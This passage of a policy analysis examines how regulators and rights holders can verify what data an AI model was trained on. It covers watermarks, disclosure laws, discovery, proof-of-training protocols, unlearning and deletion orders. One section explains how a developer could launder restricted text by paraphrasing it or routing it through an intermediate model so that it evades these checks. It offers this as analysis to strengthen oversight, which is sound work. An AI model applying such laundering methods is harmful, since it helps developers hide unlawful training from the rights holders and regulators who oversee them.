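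Some watermarks are unsafe for checking what a model was trained on. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that one scheme, WaterMax, gave a p-value of one in a million for a model that had not been trained on watermarked text. Even a genuine trace doesn't prove that a rival abused an account, because users post chatbot answers on public websites, where the rival could have collected them.

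### Disclosure laws and court discovery

The EU's training summaries settle few disputes, partly because the template has developers list the top 10 percent of domains by volume of scraped text, but not individual works.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems released since 2022. They must state the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge declined to suspend the law in March 2026.

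Discovery, in which the parties to a US lawsuit must hand over evidence, can uncover much more. It revealed Meta employees' messages about using pirated books. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on isolated computers. The lawyers spent more than 150 hours on this before OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results in November 2024. Discovery is slow and expensive. It also requires a court with power over the developer, so it is of little use against a company in China.

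### Proof of training data

A developer could instead prove what data it used to train a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data, its order, the code and the random seeds. It gives an inspector hashes of these files, short codes that would reveal any later change.
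2. The inspector later receives the files, reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy.
3. The inspector also checks that each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the data it is supposed to have just read. Data that the developer listed but never used would show no such effect.

Banaei and colleagues clearly saw the effect behind the third step: the probability a model assigned to a document jumped after the model trained on it, then faded. By the end of the run, documents from the first sixth kept at most 21 percent of the measured jump. But a small amount of undeclared data can escape this check unless the inspector happens to rerun the part of training that contains it.

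Different chips round numbers differently, so rerunning part of the training can give a different result even when the developer has been honest. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 how to get identical results on different types of chip, for models of up to about 120 million parameters. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer keep the data secret. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 23,852 steps of the OLMo stage would take about eight months, even for a model that small. Rerunning samples of the training is more practical for now, but the developer has to show the inspector its data.

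### How laundering defeats the checks

A developer can have a model rewrite restricted text before training, which costs about a cent for a whole book at the earlier estimate of 9 cents per million tokens. Rewriting removes canary strings and leaves few of the original sentences to extract. Even a change of file format weakens membership tests. When Banaei and colleagues trained on text from papers' source files and tested on text from the PDFs, the effect was only about a third as large, and paraphrasing changes text far more than that. Paraphrasing can also remove watermarks. Pan and colleagues, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), eliminated inherited watermarks by paraphrasing the teacher model's answers in ways designed to break the pattern.

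An intermediate model makes the use of restricted text harder to detect. If one company trains a model on restricted text and a second company trains only on that model's output, the second company's records could pass every step of a proof of training data, because that company never had the restricted text.

Invented facts can survive both kinds of laundering. If an encyclopedia includes a village that doesn't exist, a model that describes the village must have learned about it from the encyclopedia or from something based on it. A medical publisher can't responsibly plant false facts, but its rare mistakes may serve the same purpose. The other surviving evidence is in the files of the company that did the rewriting, since it needed the original first. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to keep the source documents and prompts behind their synthetic data, and to name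 the models that wrote it.

### What can follow a breach

Unlearning takes less computation than retraining. It tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on the data, but so far it mostly hides knowledge. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), found that models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger (2024) retaught models some of the unlearned facts and found that they recovered 88 percent of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the others.

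Regulators can order a company to delete a model. Besides the Everalbum case, the US Federal Trade Commission in 2022 required WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) to destroy algorithms built with children's data, and in 2023 required Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that national authorities may order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. An order should also cover synthetic data and student models made with the banned model, or the developer can keep most of what that model learned.

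Damages deter copying only if owners are likely to detect and prove it. Anthropic's settlement cost $3,109 per book, compared with an illustrative $20 to buy and scan one. A developer that cared only about money would save by copying if it expected to pay that much for fewer than one in 155 of the books it copied. Laundering the data could make payment less likely than that. If the aim was to keep a capability from a rival, damages do little good, because the rival keeps the model.
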